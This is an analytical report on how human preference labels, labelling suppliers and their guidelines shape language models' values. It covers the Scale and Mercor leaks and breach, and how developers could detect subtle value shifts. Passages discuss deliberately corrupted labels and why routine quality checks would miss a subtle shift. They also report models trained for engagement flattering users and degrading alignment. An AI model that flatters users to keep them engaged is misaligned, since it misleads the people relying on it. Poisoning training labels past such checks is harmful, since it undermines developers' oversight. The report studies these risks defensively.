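None of the six leaks shows that a rule changed a released model. The journalists had instructions and sometimes workers' accounts of them, but not the labels or the training runs. Labellers may have ignored a rule, the developer may have discarded their work, or later training may have outweighed it.

In July 2025, five months after Business Insider described the tutors' instructions, Grok produced hate speech that included praise for Adolf Hitler. According to PolitiFact, Grok's training, including how xAI told it to respond, probably played a role, as did the material it collects, which includes posts on X. The tutors' ratings may also have contributed, but no one has separated their effect from that of these other factors.

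Apple could test how the changes to its guidelines affect a model. It could give the same pairs of answers to two groups of labellers, one with the 2024 guidelines and one with the 2025 guidelines, then train a model on each set of labels and compare what the models write about vaccines. Outsiders can't run this experiment without the full guidelines and the answers.

In the closest published experiment, Huang and colleagues gave two models different written principles, which made them behave differently. Written rules can therefore change a model when an AI applies them. Human labellers who are short of time and unsure what a rule means would probably apply it less consistently, so a leaked guideline could have a smaller effect.

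### Published rules

Some developers now publish rules for their models, which makes it clearer who is responsible for those rules. When OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, it said it intended researchers and labellers to use it as guidelines for RLHF. If a supplier added its own restrictions, anyone who saw its instructions could compare them with the published text and point to the difference.

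With Constitutional AI, the model that compares the answers has the discretion labellers would otherwise have, and no supplier has to interpret the developer's principles for a workforce. In a description of its original constitution quoted by Buyl and colleagues, Anthropic says the model "pulls one of these principles each time" it compares two answers. The model sees every principle many times during training.

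This procedure settles conflicts by how many principles favour each answer, which readers of the list could easily miss. Suppose the model draws principles with equal probability, and for one pair of answers, six principles favour A, two favour B and the rest favour neither. When a relevant principle is drawn, it favours A three-quarters of the time. If the six are all versions of "avoid harm" and the two are about free speech, harm avoidance wins mostly because the developer wrote it down more often. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that explains its reasons and how Claude should weigh competing values. This gives the model more guidance on conflicts, but the model still has to apply it to each case.

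Published principles leave out most of what a labeller sees. Outsiders generally can't read the worked examples, the answers to labellers' questions, the supplier's additions or the standard reviewers use to reject a label. Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, understands why Meta kept its standards confidential but considers such documents among the best available guides to how a system will behave. Buyl and colleagues want developers to record the reasons for discretionary choices and report measures of discretion alongside their models and datasets.

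The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on the type and origin of their training data and how they obtained, selected and curated it. This documentation is mostly for regulators, and providers must give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Preference labels seem to fall under "training data", so a regulator could probably ask about them. However, the Act's list of required documentation for general-purpose models doesn't include labelling instructions, although its separate list for high-risk systems does include labelling procedures.

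Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information about its design and use, are exempt from this technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Like other providers, they must still publish a summary of the content they trained on, but they can write it without disclosing what they told labellers to prefer.

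## Do the labellers' own values end up in the model?

Guidelines leave many close cases to the labellers' own judgement. If most labellers in a pool lean the same way on these cases, even slightly, training can make the model choose that way almost every time.

In the election example, a 60–40 split among labellers turned into a model that gives the majority's answer, A, about 98% of the time. The split produces a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and with a penalty weight β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. The outcome changes with the split, the penalty and the starting model:

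| Labellers who choose A | Model gives A: β = 1, indifferent start | Model gives A: β = 0.1, indifferent start | Model gives A: β = 0.1, start gives A 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 7% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 37% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the 40% who prefer B are a distinct group, such as religious users who want comfort from their faith, the model gives their preferred answer only 2% of the time, even though it got 40% of the labels. The mix of labellers matters most when opinion is almost evenly divided. If support for A rises from 45% to 55%, the model goes from giving A 12% of the time to giving it 88% of the time.

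With β at 1, the model would reproduce the labellers' vote, including their mistakes. If 10% of labellers chose a wrong answer because they didn't check it, the model would give that answer 10% of the time. The formula doesn't distinguish a minority's values from its errors. Many developers lose that distinction even earlier because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, they train reward models to predict the majority label and filter out or play down the items with the most disagreement.

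The formula simplifies real training, where a chatbot has far more than two possible answers and developers usually stop before they reach the exact solution. It still suggests that labellers' values can reach the model if groups of labellers choose differently, if the answers they compare give them a chance to do so, and if the starting model doesn't lean too far the other way.

### Do different people choose different answers?

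Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and paid them £9 an hour. They asked each participant to hold six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something connected to the participant's values, and two on something controversial where the participant lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider. Participants had no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so they used their own standards.

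Groups differed in what they asked about. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for example, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Groups also ranked the models differently. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama-7b fell seven places among those in Asia. Some of this variation is noise, because random samples of 100 people also disagreed about which of the top ten models was best, and some people gave the same answer very different scores on different occasions.

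Kirk and colleagues then simulated giving a small group the power to choose a model for everybody. They drew 100 people from the US sample, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how well it suited others. Drawing only men tended to produce a worse choice for the population as a whole. Drawing only white people seemed to produce a slightly better choice, on average, for the whole population than a representative draw, but a worse one for people who weren't white.

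No model suited most people. The most popular one in the US sample beat three randomly chosen rivals 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

These are choices between finished models, which differ in length, formatting and willingness to answer as well as in values. PRISM participants gave refusals lower scores, for instance. They also disagreed about how important it is for a model to reflect their values, rating this 54 out of 100 on average with a wide spread, compared with averages of 86 to 89 for qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness.

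Researchers at Meta tried to isolate values by preparing answers that deliberately differed in them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers to each. Most sets contrasted traditional values with secular ones, or an emphasis on security with one on self-expression, and also included a balanced answer and the default answer from one of Meta's Llama models.

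Participants' average choices clustered around the balanced answers, but in every country a substantial number leaned clearly in each direction. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 chatbots, whose English answers were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side. The range of the chatbots' answers covered only 41% of the participants' scores. Some of the spread among people must be chance, because each person saw an average of 14 prompts about these two contrasts, or about seven for each if they were evenly divided. With so few prompts, someone picking answers at random would often end up some way from the middle.

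The team then collected Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labellers in the same five countries. The labellers earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. In Anthropic's 2022 data, 115 people made all the comparisons, and only one person judged each prompt.

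### Whose opinions do trained models express?

The best-known evidence that labellers' opinions reach the model is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, it compared each model's probabilities for the answer options with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The similarity score is 1 when the two match perfectly. If people answer "a great deal", the score falls further when the model's answer is "not at all" than when it is "a fair amount".

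| Group | Similarity to OpenAI's davinci, before feedback training | Similarity to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, after feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

In this study's table, OpenAI's later model is less similar to liberals, conservatives, richer people and poorer people than the earlier one, though it moved further from conservatives and poorer people than from the other two groups. People usually remember the study for finding that OpenAI's models moved towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. The later model, text-davinci-003, became less similar to all four groups in large part because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is higher than his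 rating among actual liberals. We would expect this if training amplifies majorities, but the study didn't test that explanation.

The groups that OpenAI's models matched best resemble the labellers for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated. Hardly any were over 65, and the models matched older Americans badly. Models without feedback training also matched older Americans badly, so the labellers can't be the whole reason. AI21's feedback-trained model also stayed close to the models without it. Santurkar and colleagues warn that their results don't identify OpenAI's labellers, because the company hasn't disclosed the data or the workforce behind its commercial models.

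Reward models offer a more direct test, because they learn from the labels before the chatbot does. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven open reward models score each possible answer to 493 of the same poll questions and converted the scores into probabilities. The results came closest to the answers of less formally educated people from the American South, almost the opposite of the 2023 result for OpenAI's models.

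The seven models also had fairly similar rankings of which groups they matched best. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.67, and it was 0.91 for income groups. A shared pool of labellers is unlikely to explain this, since different organisations trained the models on different data, some of it labelled by AI models. The models might have inherited the pattern from pretraining, because the models in the 2023 study that had only been pretrained also came closest to people on low incomes. The pattern could also be partly an artefact, because a reward model that gives all the options similar scores will have nearly even probabilities, and so will look most like whichever group gave the most varied answers.

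Other biases vary in direction. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models preferred sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but sentences that fitted stereotypes about gender and professions. These biases nearly cancelled out when averaged. Their direction also differed between models, so a developer who picks a reward model for its overall score may get a different set of prejudices without noticing.

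### Values may arrive before the preference labels do

These studies all looked at finished models, but *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed models through training. The researchers took four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and saved copies as training went on. Each copy answered 550 questions five times each. The questions covered 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

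Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the example answers. The WildChat dataset consists of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot that tended to avoid taking sides, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The Alpaca dataset is machine-written, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. Training on it raised the same model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

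The researchers then trained these models on preference labels from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic's 2022 data and reported "minimal to no value drift", but their table is less clear-cut. With UltraFeedback, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and by 0.27 under SimPO, a variant of DPO. Both are larger than the 0.15 shift from Alpaca that the paper treats as evidence that fine-tuning is powerful. Most of the other shifts in the table were around 0.1 or less. An AI model produced UltraFeedback's labels, so only the results with Anthropic's data are about human labellers. In those results, stances on abortion hardly moved.

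Bhatia and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the small shifts. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually took much the same position and differed in length, tone or style. A labeller with strong views on immigration can't express them by choosing between two neutral answers.

To test this, the researchers had another model write supportive and opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data the supportive answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected. Training on the first version with DPO raised the smaller Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. Training on the second shifted the model only partly toward opposition, which it had rarely expressed before.

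PPO hardly changed the model's stance on immigration in either version. The paper attributes this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. But PPO had moved support for immigration by 0.11 with the ordinary UltraFeedback labels, even though the answers there differed much less. The null result may therefore depend on how the researchers set up those runs, and it isn't good evidence that reinforcement learning protects a model from its labellers. The paper does cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern for safety behaviour in Google's Gemini, where most of the change also seemed to come from supervised fine-tuning.

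### What the base model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model, the base model, to give scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They gave each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

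An earlier comparison looked at two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom". The new study found this pattern across the ten models and 54 versions of the question, with Llama-based models ranking words about individual achievement relatively higher and Gemma-based models ranking words about relationships relatively higher. The difference was moderate, and both groups ranked relationship words highly. On average, these words made up five of the top ten for the Gemma group and nearly four for the Llama group.

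The researchers trained their own reward models on both bases, with identical data and settings, to find out how much preference data it takes to remove the difference. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed. They needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly close it. The same number didn't close the gap between a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, and either of the others. Another team's reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases as well.

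Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is a choice about values. This matters for open-weight developers because few of them can buy 100,000 human labels. The experiments are narrow, though. One-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever are very different from advice about a divorce, and they didn't train chatbots with these reward models to see whether the chatbots' conversations differed. They also used relatively small models for the training runs. The gap between "Love" and "Freedom" in the underlying chat models tended to grow with size, so larger reward models might need even more data.

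### When the choice of labellers matters

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that the available answers can limit how much labellers' values affect a model. They kept the prompts and answers from PRISM but replaced the human scores with choices by GPT-4o, which they told to pick the answer closer to one value, such as tradition. This imitates labellers who all share one value and apply it every time, apart from GPT-4o's errors. They trained two Llama models on these choices, and the trained models beat the originals on the chosen value only about half the time, as they would by chance. When the researchers used answers written to differ in values, the trained models won about 70 to 90% of the time.

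Chatbots rarely produce the answers that some labellers would prefer. In the same study, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from one model included a traditional one. If each answer has the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance is about 4%, and only about 8% of pairs of answers will contrast a traditional answer with another kind. In the other 92%, traditional and secular labellers have nothing to disagree about on that point.

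Hiring more conservatives, or more people over 65, would therefore probably change a model's opinions on immigration very little, as long as the developer kept sampling ordinary pairs of responses. The labellers would still affect the length, tone and format of the model's responses, because pairs often differ in those ways, but people of different politics may well agree about them.

Refusals are different because when one answer helps with a borderline request and the other declines, the two differ on exactly the point people disagree about. A modest majority of labellers could then decide what the model does. Buyl and colleagues also found that reward models trained on safety data can learn much of how labellers rank conflicting principles. Developers therefore have good reason to care who the labellers are for questions such as how cautiously a chatbot should talk about drugs.

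The evidence also suggests that labellers who compare answers often have less influence on a model's values than other people involved in training it. The people who select the prompts and decide how to sample the answers determine which values labellers can express. Those who write the examples for supervised fine-tuning may set the model's stance before labellers compare any answers. Suppliers' workers have also written such examples, so their values could enter a model that way even if their preference labels hardly matter.

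### What it would take to represent more people

The cheapest fix is to give labellers more varied answers. Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", and the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. The method costs little more than ordinary sampling, but the answers come from an unusual instruction, so they may be less typical of what the chatbot would write to a user. Recruitment also becomes more important, because a lopsided pool of labellers can push the model much further towards their own values when the answers differ in values.

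A developer can correct an unbalanced pool of labellers by weighting their labels. Coyne thinks weighting by group may be justified when labels are meant to show what a community thinks or to carry the public's authority, but probably not when labellers are standing in for the designers. Suppose 80 of 100 labellers are under 45 and 20 are older, while the public is evenly divided between the two groups. Each older person's label must then count four times as much as a younger person's. This makes the result noisier, and the 100 labels give about as much information as 64 from a balanced sample. Weighting also leaves majority rule in place, so a 40% minority can still end up with 2% of the answers even when its share is measured correctly.

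Group-aware reward models try to change that. The developer trains a separate score for each group, then chooses a rule for combining them. Suppose group X is 60% of the public and group Y 40%, and they score three answers like this:

| Answer | Group X | Group Y | Weighted average | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 0.2 | −1 |
| C, a compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

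Averaging favours A, while a rule that prioritises the worst-off group favours C, which is nobody's first choice but is acceptable to both groups. Since participants in the Meta survey clustered around balanced answers, such compromises may be popular as well as fair.

However, the rule depends on what counts as zero for each group, and the labels can't settle that. They fix only the gaps between scores, so adding two points to all of group Y's scores would fit its labels equally well. A's lower score would then rise to 1, while B's would stay at −1 and C's at 0.5, so the rule would choose A instead. The developer has to set each group's zero before it can say which group is worst off, and it also has to decide which groups to recognise. A rule that protects the worst-off group gives a small group with extreme views something close to a veto, and it gives no protection to people who don't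 fit any of the chosen groups.

Separate scores need more data too. Community Alignment averages about 47,000 comparisons for each of its five countries, less than half the roughly 100,000 that Christian and colleagues needed to mostly offset one difference between two base models. Dividing each country by religion or age would leave far fewer comparisons per group. Reward models that share what they learn across groups should need fewer labels, but they may also apply the largest group's preferences to the others.

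Personalisation adapts the model to each user, so groups' preferences don't have to be combined. Telling a model which group to represent isn't enough. Santurkar and colleagues found that this made most models somewhat more similar to the group, but the models still matched some groups better than others. Elle found no evidence that it corrected the reward models. Training on individuals' preferences is more promising but needs detailed records about each person. *PRISM-X* (2026) experiments with personalised fine-tuning and used PRISM because few datasets have the necessary information. The median PRISM participant had only six conversations, compared with 26 in Community Alignment.

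Santurkar and colleagues warn that personalisation could also reinforce people's existing views. Personalisation doesn't help when the same rule has to apply to everyone. A chatbot can't satisfy both a user who wants instructions for a weapon and a neighbour who wants it to refuse.

Coyne mainly recommends dividing labelling into separate dimensions and treating each one differently. A developer could use majority votes for factual accuracy, where disagreement is mostly error, and keep group-aware methods for the smaller number of questions where people's values differ. This would avoid paying for a representative panel on factual questions. But group-aware methods require the developer to know who made each label, and most preference datasets record little or nothing about the labellers.

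## Is reliance on a few suppliers a safety risk?

A supplier recruits labellers, rates their work and decides who gets which task, so it knows much more about them than the developer does. If developers depend on a few such firms, one supplier's habits could affect many models, a developer's competitor could buy a stake in its supplier, outsiders could get hold of confidential files, or someone could deliberately corrupt the labels.

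### One supplier, many models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are among the largest developers, have all bought from both Surge and Mercor. Surge works with all four, according to Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025), a podcast episode with Surge's founder. Forbes also lists Microsoft and the French developer Mistral as Surge clients. Mercor's main clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to 茄子's digest of reporting by The Information, and Meta was also a customer until at least April 2026. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

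Suppliers' own claims go further. NDTV reported that Mercor's Brendan Foody wrote in November 2026 that the company builds evaluations and training data "for every frontier lab". Scale AI says on its web page *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions* that 90% of leading generative AI developers rely on it. Such claims need some caution, because Lambert writes in Interconnects that suppliers have listed companies he worked with as customers when those companies had never used them.

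Even when every developer writes its own guidelines, a supplier's habits could get into its clients' labels, for example through its choice of labellers. Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, said in Lenny's Podcast's *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025) that Surge gathers thousands of signals on its workers, including their keystrokes, their speed and whether their output improves a model, and uses them to decide who is good enough for which project.

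Chen gives the example of an eight-line poem about the moon. Surge wants people who judge its imagery, surprise and emotional force, with an eye for subtlety, rather than only checking that it has eight lines and contains the word "moon". Surge's taste may well be better, but if the same people judge poems for several developers, the developers' chatbots could all start to write the kind of poem Surge likes. According to Interconnects, suppliers say they don't reuse one client's data for another, but they could still assign the same people to both clients.

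Sharing a supplier can make the same error more likely to affect every model, but it doesn't necessarily make errors more common. Suppose four developers buy labels, and any supplier has a 10% chance of introducing a harmful habit that its customers miss. If all four use one supplier, there is a 10% chance that all four models pick up the habit. If each uses a different supplier, the chance that at least one model is affected rises to about 34%, but the chance that all four are affected falls to 1 in 10,000. On average, 0.4 models are affected either way.

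When developers rely on the same few suppliers, their models go wrong in the same ways. A user who doubts one chatbot's advice can't get an independent second opinion from another, and a developer that compares its model with its rivals' won't see anything unusual.

Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots resemble one another, but this can't be attributed to suppliers, because developers also pretrain on similar text and sometimes use the same AI judges. A better test would be whether a developer's models become more like those of its new supplier's other clients after it switches suppliers. Several large developers switched in 2025, but outsiders would need to know which labels went into which model to run this test.

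### When a competitor buys into the supplier

The switch began when Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* notes that suppliers often see customers' proprietary datasets and prototype products. The deal therefore raised concerns that Meta could learn what its rivals were developing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025).

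That is mainly a commercial concern. It becomes a safety concern if the owner can influence the labels as well as see them. For example, a supplier could assign its weaker labellers to its owner's rival, or let quality slip on the rival's safety data. The reporting on Scale describes customers' fears of exposure but contains no allegation that Meta interfered with anyone's labels.

Google was Scale's largest customer. It spent $150 million with Scale in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025, according to Reuters figures in Verdict. Within days of the deal, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave and was already talking to Scale's competitors.

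OpenAI's departure is less clearly a response to the Meta deal. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, at first signalled that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. A spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out, but told Fortune that it had started doing so before the deal, because it needed more specialised data.

By November 2025, Scale's website no longer listed OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers, according to CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025). Scale's chief financial officer said the company was "not captive to Meta" and still did business with all its customers. That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement.

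Scale nevertheless took in just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million the year before, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Scale was shifting its investment towards applications, so the increase doesn't mean that its labelling customers came back.

Much of the labelling work went to Scale's competitors. Surge reportedly gained OpenAI and Google as customers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Mint's *The AI startup fueling ChatGPT's expertise is now valued at $10 billion* cites people familiar with Mercor's business who said its revenue quadrupled in the months after the deal. Both firms also worked for Meta. Leaving Scale reduced the developers' exposure to a supplier that a rival partly owned, but probably increased their dependence on the same two alternatives.

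The episode also supports the view that the market can deal with conflicts of interest, because buyers noticed the conflict and could leave quickly. Sacra cites Handshake's description of labelling as a commodity with low switching costs, although Handshake profits when customers switch. Other suppliers have also grown since then. Snorkel's chief executive told Reuters that its annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year.

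But Meta's stake was widely known, and a less visible conflict might not drive customers away. Nvidia, which develops models as well as selling chips, took part in Mercor's funding round in November 2026. The comparison with Meta is weak, since Nvidia was one of many investors in a $750 million round that amounted to only about 4% of Mercor's $20 billion valuation. Still, customers could better judge such ties if suppliers told them which investors can see client work.

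### Leaked files and stolen data

Two weeks after the Meta deal, Business Insider found that Scale had been running customers' projects from Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters reviewed 85 documents containing thousands of pages, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025). The documents included at least seven confidential manuals for Google, which described where its chatbot Bard struggled and how contractors should fix it. Scale had tried to hide clients' identities, but some files still carried Google's branding. Other documents contained labelled audio clips for Meta and 700 prompts for an xAI project called Xylophone.

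Scale also left spreadsheets open to the public. They listed contractors' private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". The company said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing from the systems it manages.

A manual like Google's could help a competitor or someone looking for weaknesses in a model's defences. Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files. Someone could have changed a project's instructions, and labellers would have followed the new version if nobody noticed. Ticong doesn't report any such change.

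In 2026, attackers breached Mercor. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, Mercor told its contractors that an intruder had accessed some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data, including personal information. The company says it detected and blocked the intruder quickly, though those dates span almost a week.

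It is less certain what the intruder learned about customers. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that seemed to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported unconfirmed claims online that customers' datasets and details of secret projects had also leaked. Mercor's June notice doesn't resolve this, because Mercor wrote it for contractors whose data was stolen.

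After the breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OpenAI kept its projects running while it checked whether its proprietary datasets had been exposed, and said its users' data was unaffected, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. Meta had still not resumed work in late July, 茄子 reports. The breach did little lasting damage to Mercor's standing with investors, who in November valued it at twice what they had a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

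Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack, so the breach isn't good evidence that suppliers protect data worse than developers do. Scale left documents open, which is stronger evidence of carelessness because no attacker had to break in. In both cases, a single firm held confidential material from several competing developers. Spreading orders over more suppliers would reduce how much any one of them could leak, but more firms would then hold confidential material.

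### Has anyone tampered with labels?

Research shows that corrupted labels can change how a model behaves. It is harder to establish whether anyone has done this to a commercial model. The incidents at Scale and Mercor exposed weaknesses that a saboteur might use, but neither is a reported case of tampering. The contractors Scale marked as cheating aren't good examples of tampering either, since a labeller who uses a chatbot may just want to finish faster, and Scale recorded that it had banned some people by mistake.

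Public reports would be a poor way to count cases of sabotage, because suppliers and developers keep their labels confidential and a dishonest choice between two answers looks the same as a sincere one. Even a developer that found suspicious labels might be unable to tell sabotage from haste or a misunderstood guideline.

Tampering might still often fail. Labels pass through reviews, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never reaches a final model. Suppliers also have a strong incentive to prevent tampering. Sacra's *Surge AI*, a market-research profile, attributes most of Surge's growth to about 12 AI developers, so losing even one over sabotaged data could be expensive.

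These are reasons to expect few successful attacks by outsiders and little deliberate sabotage by suppliers. They apply less to habits that a supplier follows in good faith, since nobody inside the firm would try to stop those.

### What Surge's founder says about values

In a Lenny's Podcast interview, Chen puts most of the responsibility for a model's values on developers. They decide what data to ask for, how much of it should come from people and what the model should aim at, and he expects their companies' values to shape their models. He also describes Surge's job in broad terms that, taken literally, would give a supplier a great deal of power over a model's values: "We essentially teach AI models what's good and what's bad."

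Chen mainly objects to developers optimising for engagement. Having worked at Google, Facebook and Twitter, he fears that chatbots will follow social media and keep people talking by flattering them and encouraging their delusions. He also blames the public voting site LMArena, now called Arena. He says voters skim answers for a couple of seconds and pick the flashiest, so a model can climb the ranking with more emojis, bold text and longer answers even if it gets facts wrong. He also says researchers at AI companies have said that their promotions depend on the ranking, even when they believe that chasing it makes their models worse.

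Surge has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells evaluations by paid experts that compete with Arena's. It made the same case in a blog post, *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. When the interviewer asked which developer was doing better, Chen named Anthropic, a Surge customer. Paid labellers also have some of the faults he attributes to voters, including a preference for long answers.

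Chen illustrates the problem with a story about an email. In the 2025 interview, he said he had spent 30 minutes improving an unimportant message with Claude before realising he had wasted his time. Every's *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026) reports that he spent 20 rounds on such an email with another model before Claude told him to just send it. These may have been different emails, but Claude's role is reversed between the two stories, so they are weak evidence of how any developer trains its models.

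*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* describes better evidence from two Stanford researchers, Batu El and James Zou. They trained language models to win attention, purchases or votes in simulations of social media, sales and elections, and found that this could make the models behave worse by social standards. The simulations used another language model in place of real users, so the work doesn't establish how large the effect would be with people. It still supports Chen's view that the choice of target can matter a great deal, and the developer makes that choice.

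### Would developers notice a subtle shift?

The argument that supplier risk is small relies mainly on the developer's control over the process. A developer writes or approves the guidelines, tests early batches, and evaluates the finished model before release. It can also buy from several firms or employ its own labellers. These precautions should catch a supplier that delivers careless work. They are less likely to catch a subtle shift in values, because every label may look reasonable on its own. The last column below is an inference from how each check works.

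| Check | What it is good at | Would it catch a subtle shift in values? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the guidelines | Settling cases that the developer foresaw | No, since labellers still use their own judgement in close cases |
| Measuring agreement within one supplier | Finding careless or confused labellers | No, because labellers who lean the same way agree more |
| Comparing a random sample with the developer's own labels | Finding misread instructions | Rarely, because few pairs involve disputed values |
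| Buying from several suppliers | Reducing dependence on one | Only if the developer compares their labels |
| Employing labellers directly | Controlling recruitment and training | Only as a comparison, since employees have leanings too |
| Sending the same disputed pairs to different suppliers | Finding differences between labeller pools | Yes, unless the pools lean the same way |
| Testing the finished model on disputed questions | Finding changes in what users will see | Yes, for the questions it includes |

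Buying from several suppliers offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose labellers split evenly between answers A and B on a disputed topic, except at one supplier, where they prefer B by 60 to 40. If that supplier provides a third of the labels, the overall split is about 53 to 47 in favour of B. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and the penalty weight is 0.1, as earlier, the exact solution gives B about 79% of the time, compared with 98% if that supplier provided all the labels.

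A routine quality check would probably miss this. If the topic makes up 1% of the pairs, and the supplier's labellers choose B ten percentage points more often than others would, only about one label in a thousand would differ, so agreement with the developer's own labels would barely change.

Comparing suppliers only on the disputed topic is much more effective. To tell a 50–50 split from a 60–40 one, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a developer needs about 390 labels from each supplier. The labels should come from many people, because a few prolific labellers would mostly reveal their own opinions. With random sampling, the developer would need about 39,000 labels from each supplier to get 390 on that topic.

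Testing the model can be easier still, because training magnifies the lean. About 40 answers from each model are enough to distinguish one that gives B half the time from one that gives it 79% of the time, and those answers cost almost nothing. Thinking of the right questions is harder, and a developer won't find a shift on a topic it never asks about. A developer that does find one still has to work out whether a supplier, the guidelines or an earlier stage of training caused it.

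Surge and Mercor sell both training data and evaluations. If people with the same tastes produce the labels and grade the resulting model, they may approve of the habits the model learned from the labels. A developer would learn more by having a different supplier or its own staff grade the model.

Chen claims that one leading developer's models got worse for 6 to 12 months without anyone knowing, according to the episode description for Unsupervised Learning. The description doesn't identify the developer, and Chen has an interest in making the claim because Surge sells evaluations that might have caught the decline. If he is right, even a well-funded company can miss a general loss of quality for months, and a small change in values on one topic would be harder to spot.

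The best safeguard is probably for the developer to send every supplier the same fixed set of disputed pairs, repeat this with each large order, and compare the results with the finished model's answers. Covering 20 topics with two suppliers would take about 15,600 labels. A company like Google, which had planned to spend $200 million with one supplier in a year, can afford that, but it could be more labels than a small developer can buy in total.

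## What does preference data cost, and what can a small budget buy?

According to Lambert, a small contract for human preference labels costs about $500,000. Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025) gives a price of $5 to $20 per comparison, so that contract would buy 25,000 to 100,000 labels. Meta bought about 1.4 million for Llama 2 in 2023.

### How a contract uses up the money

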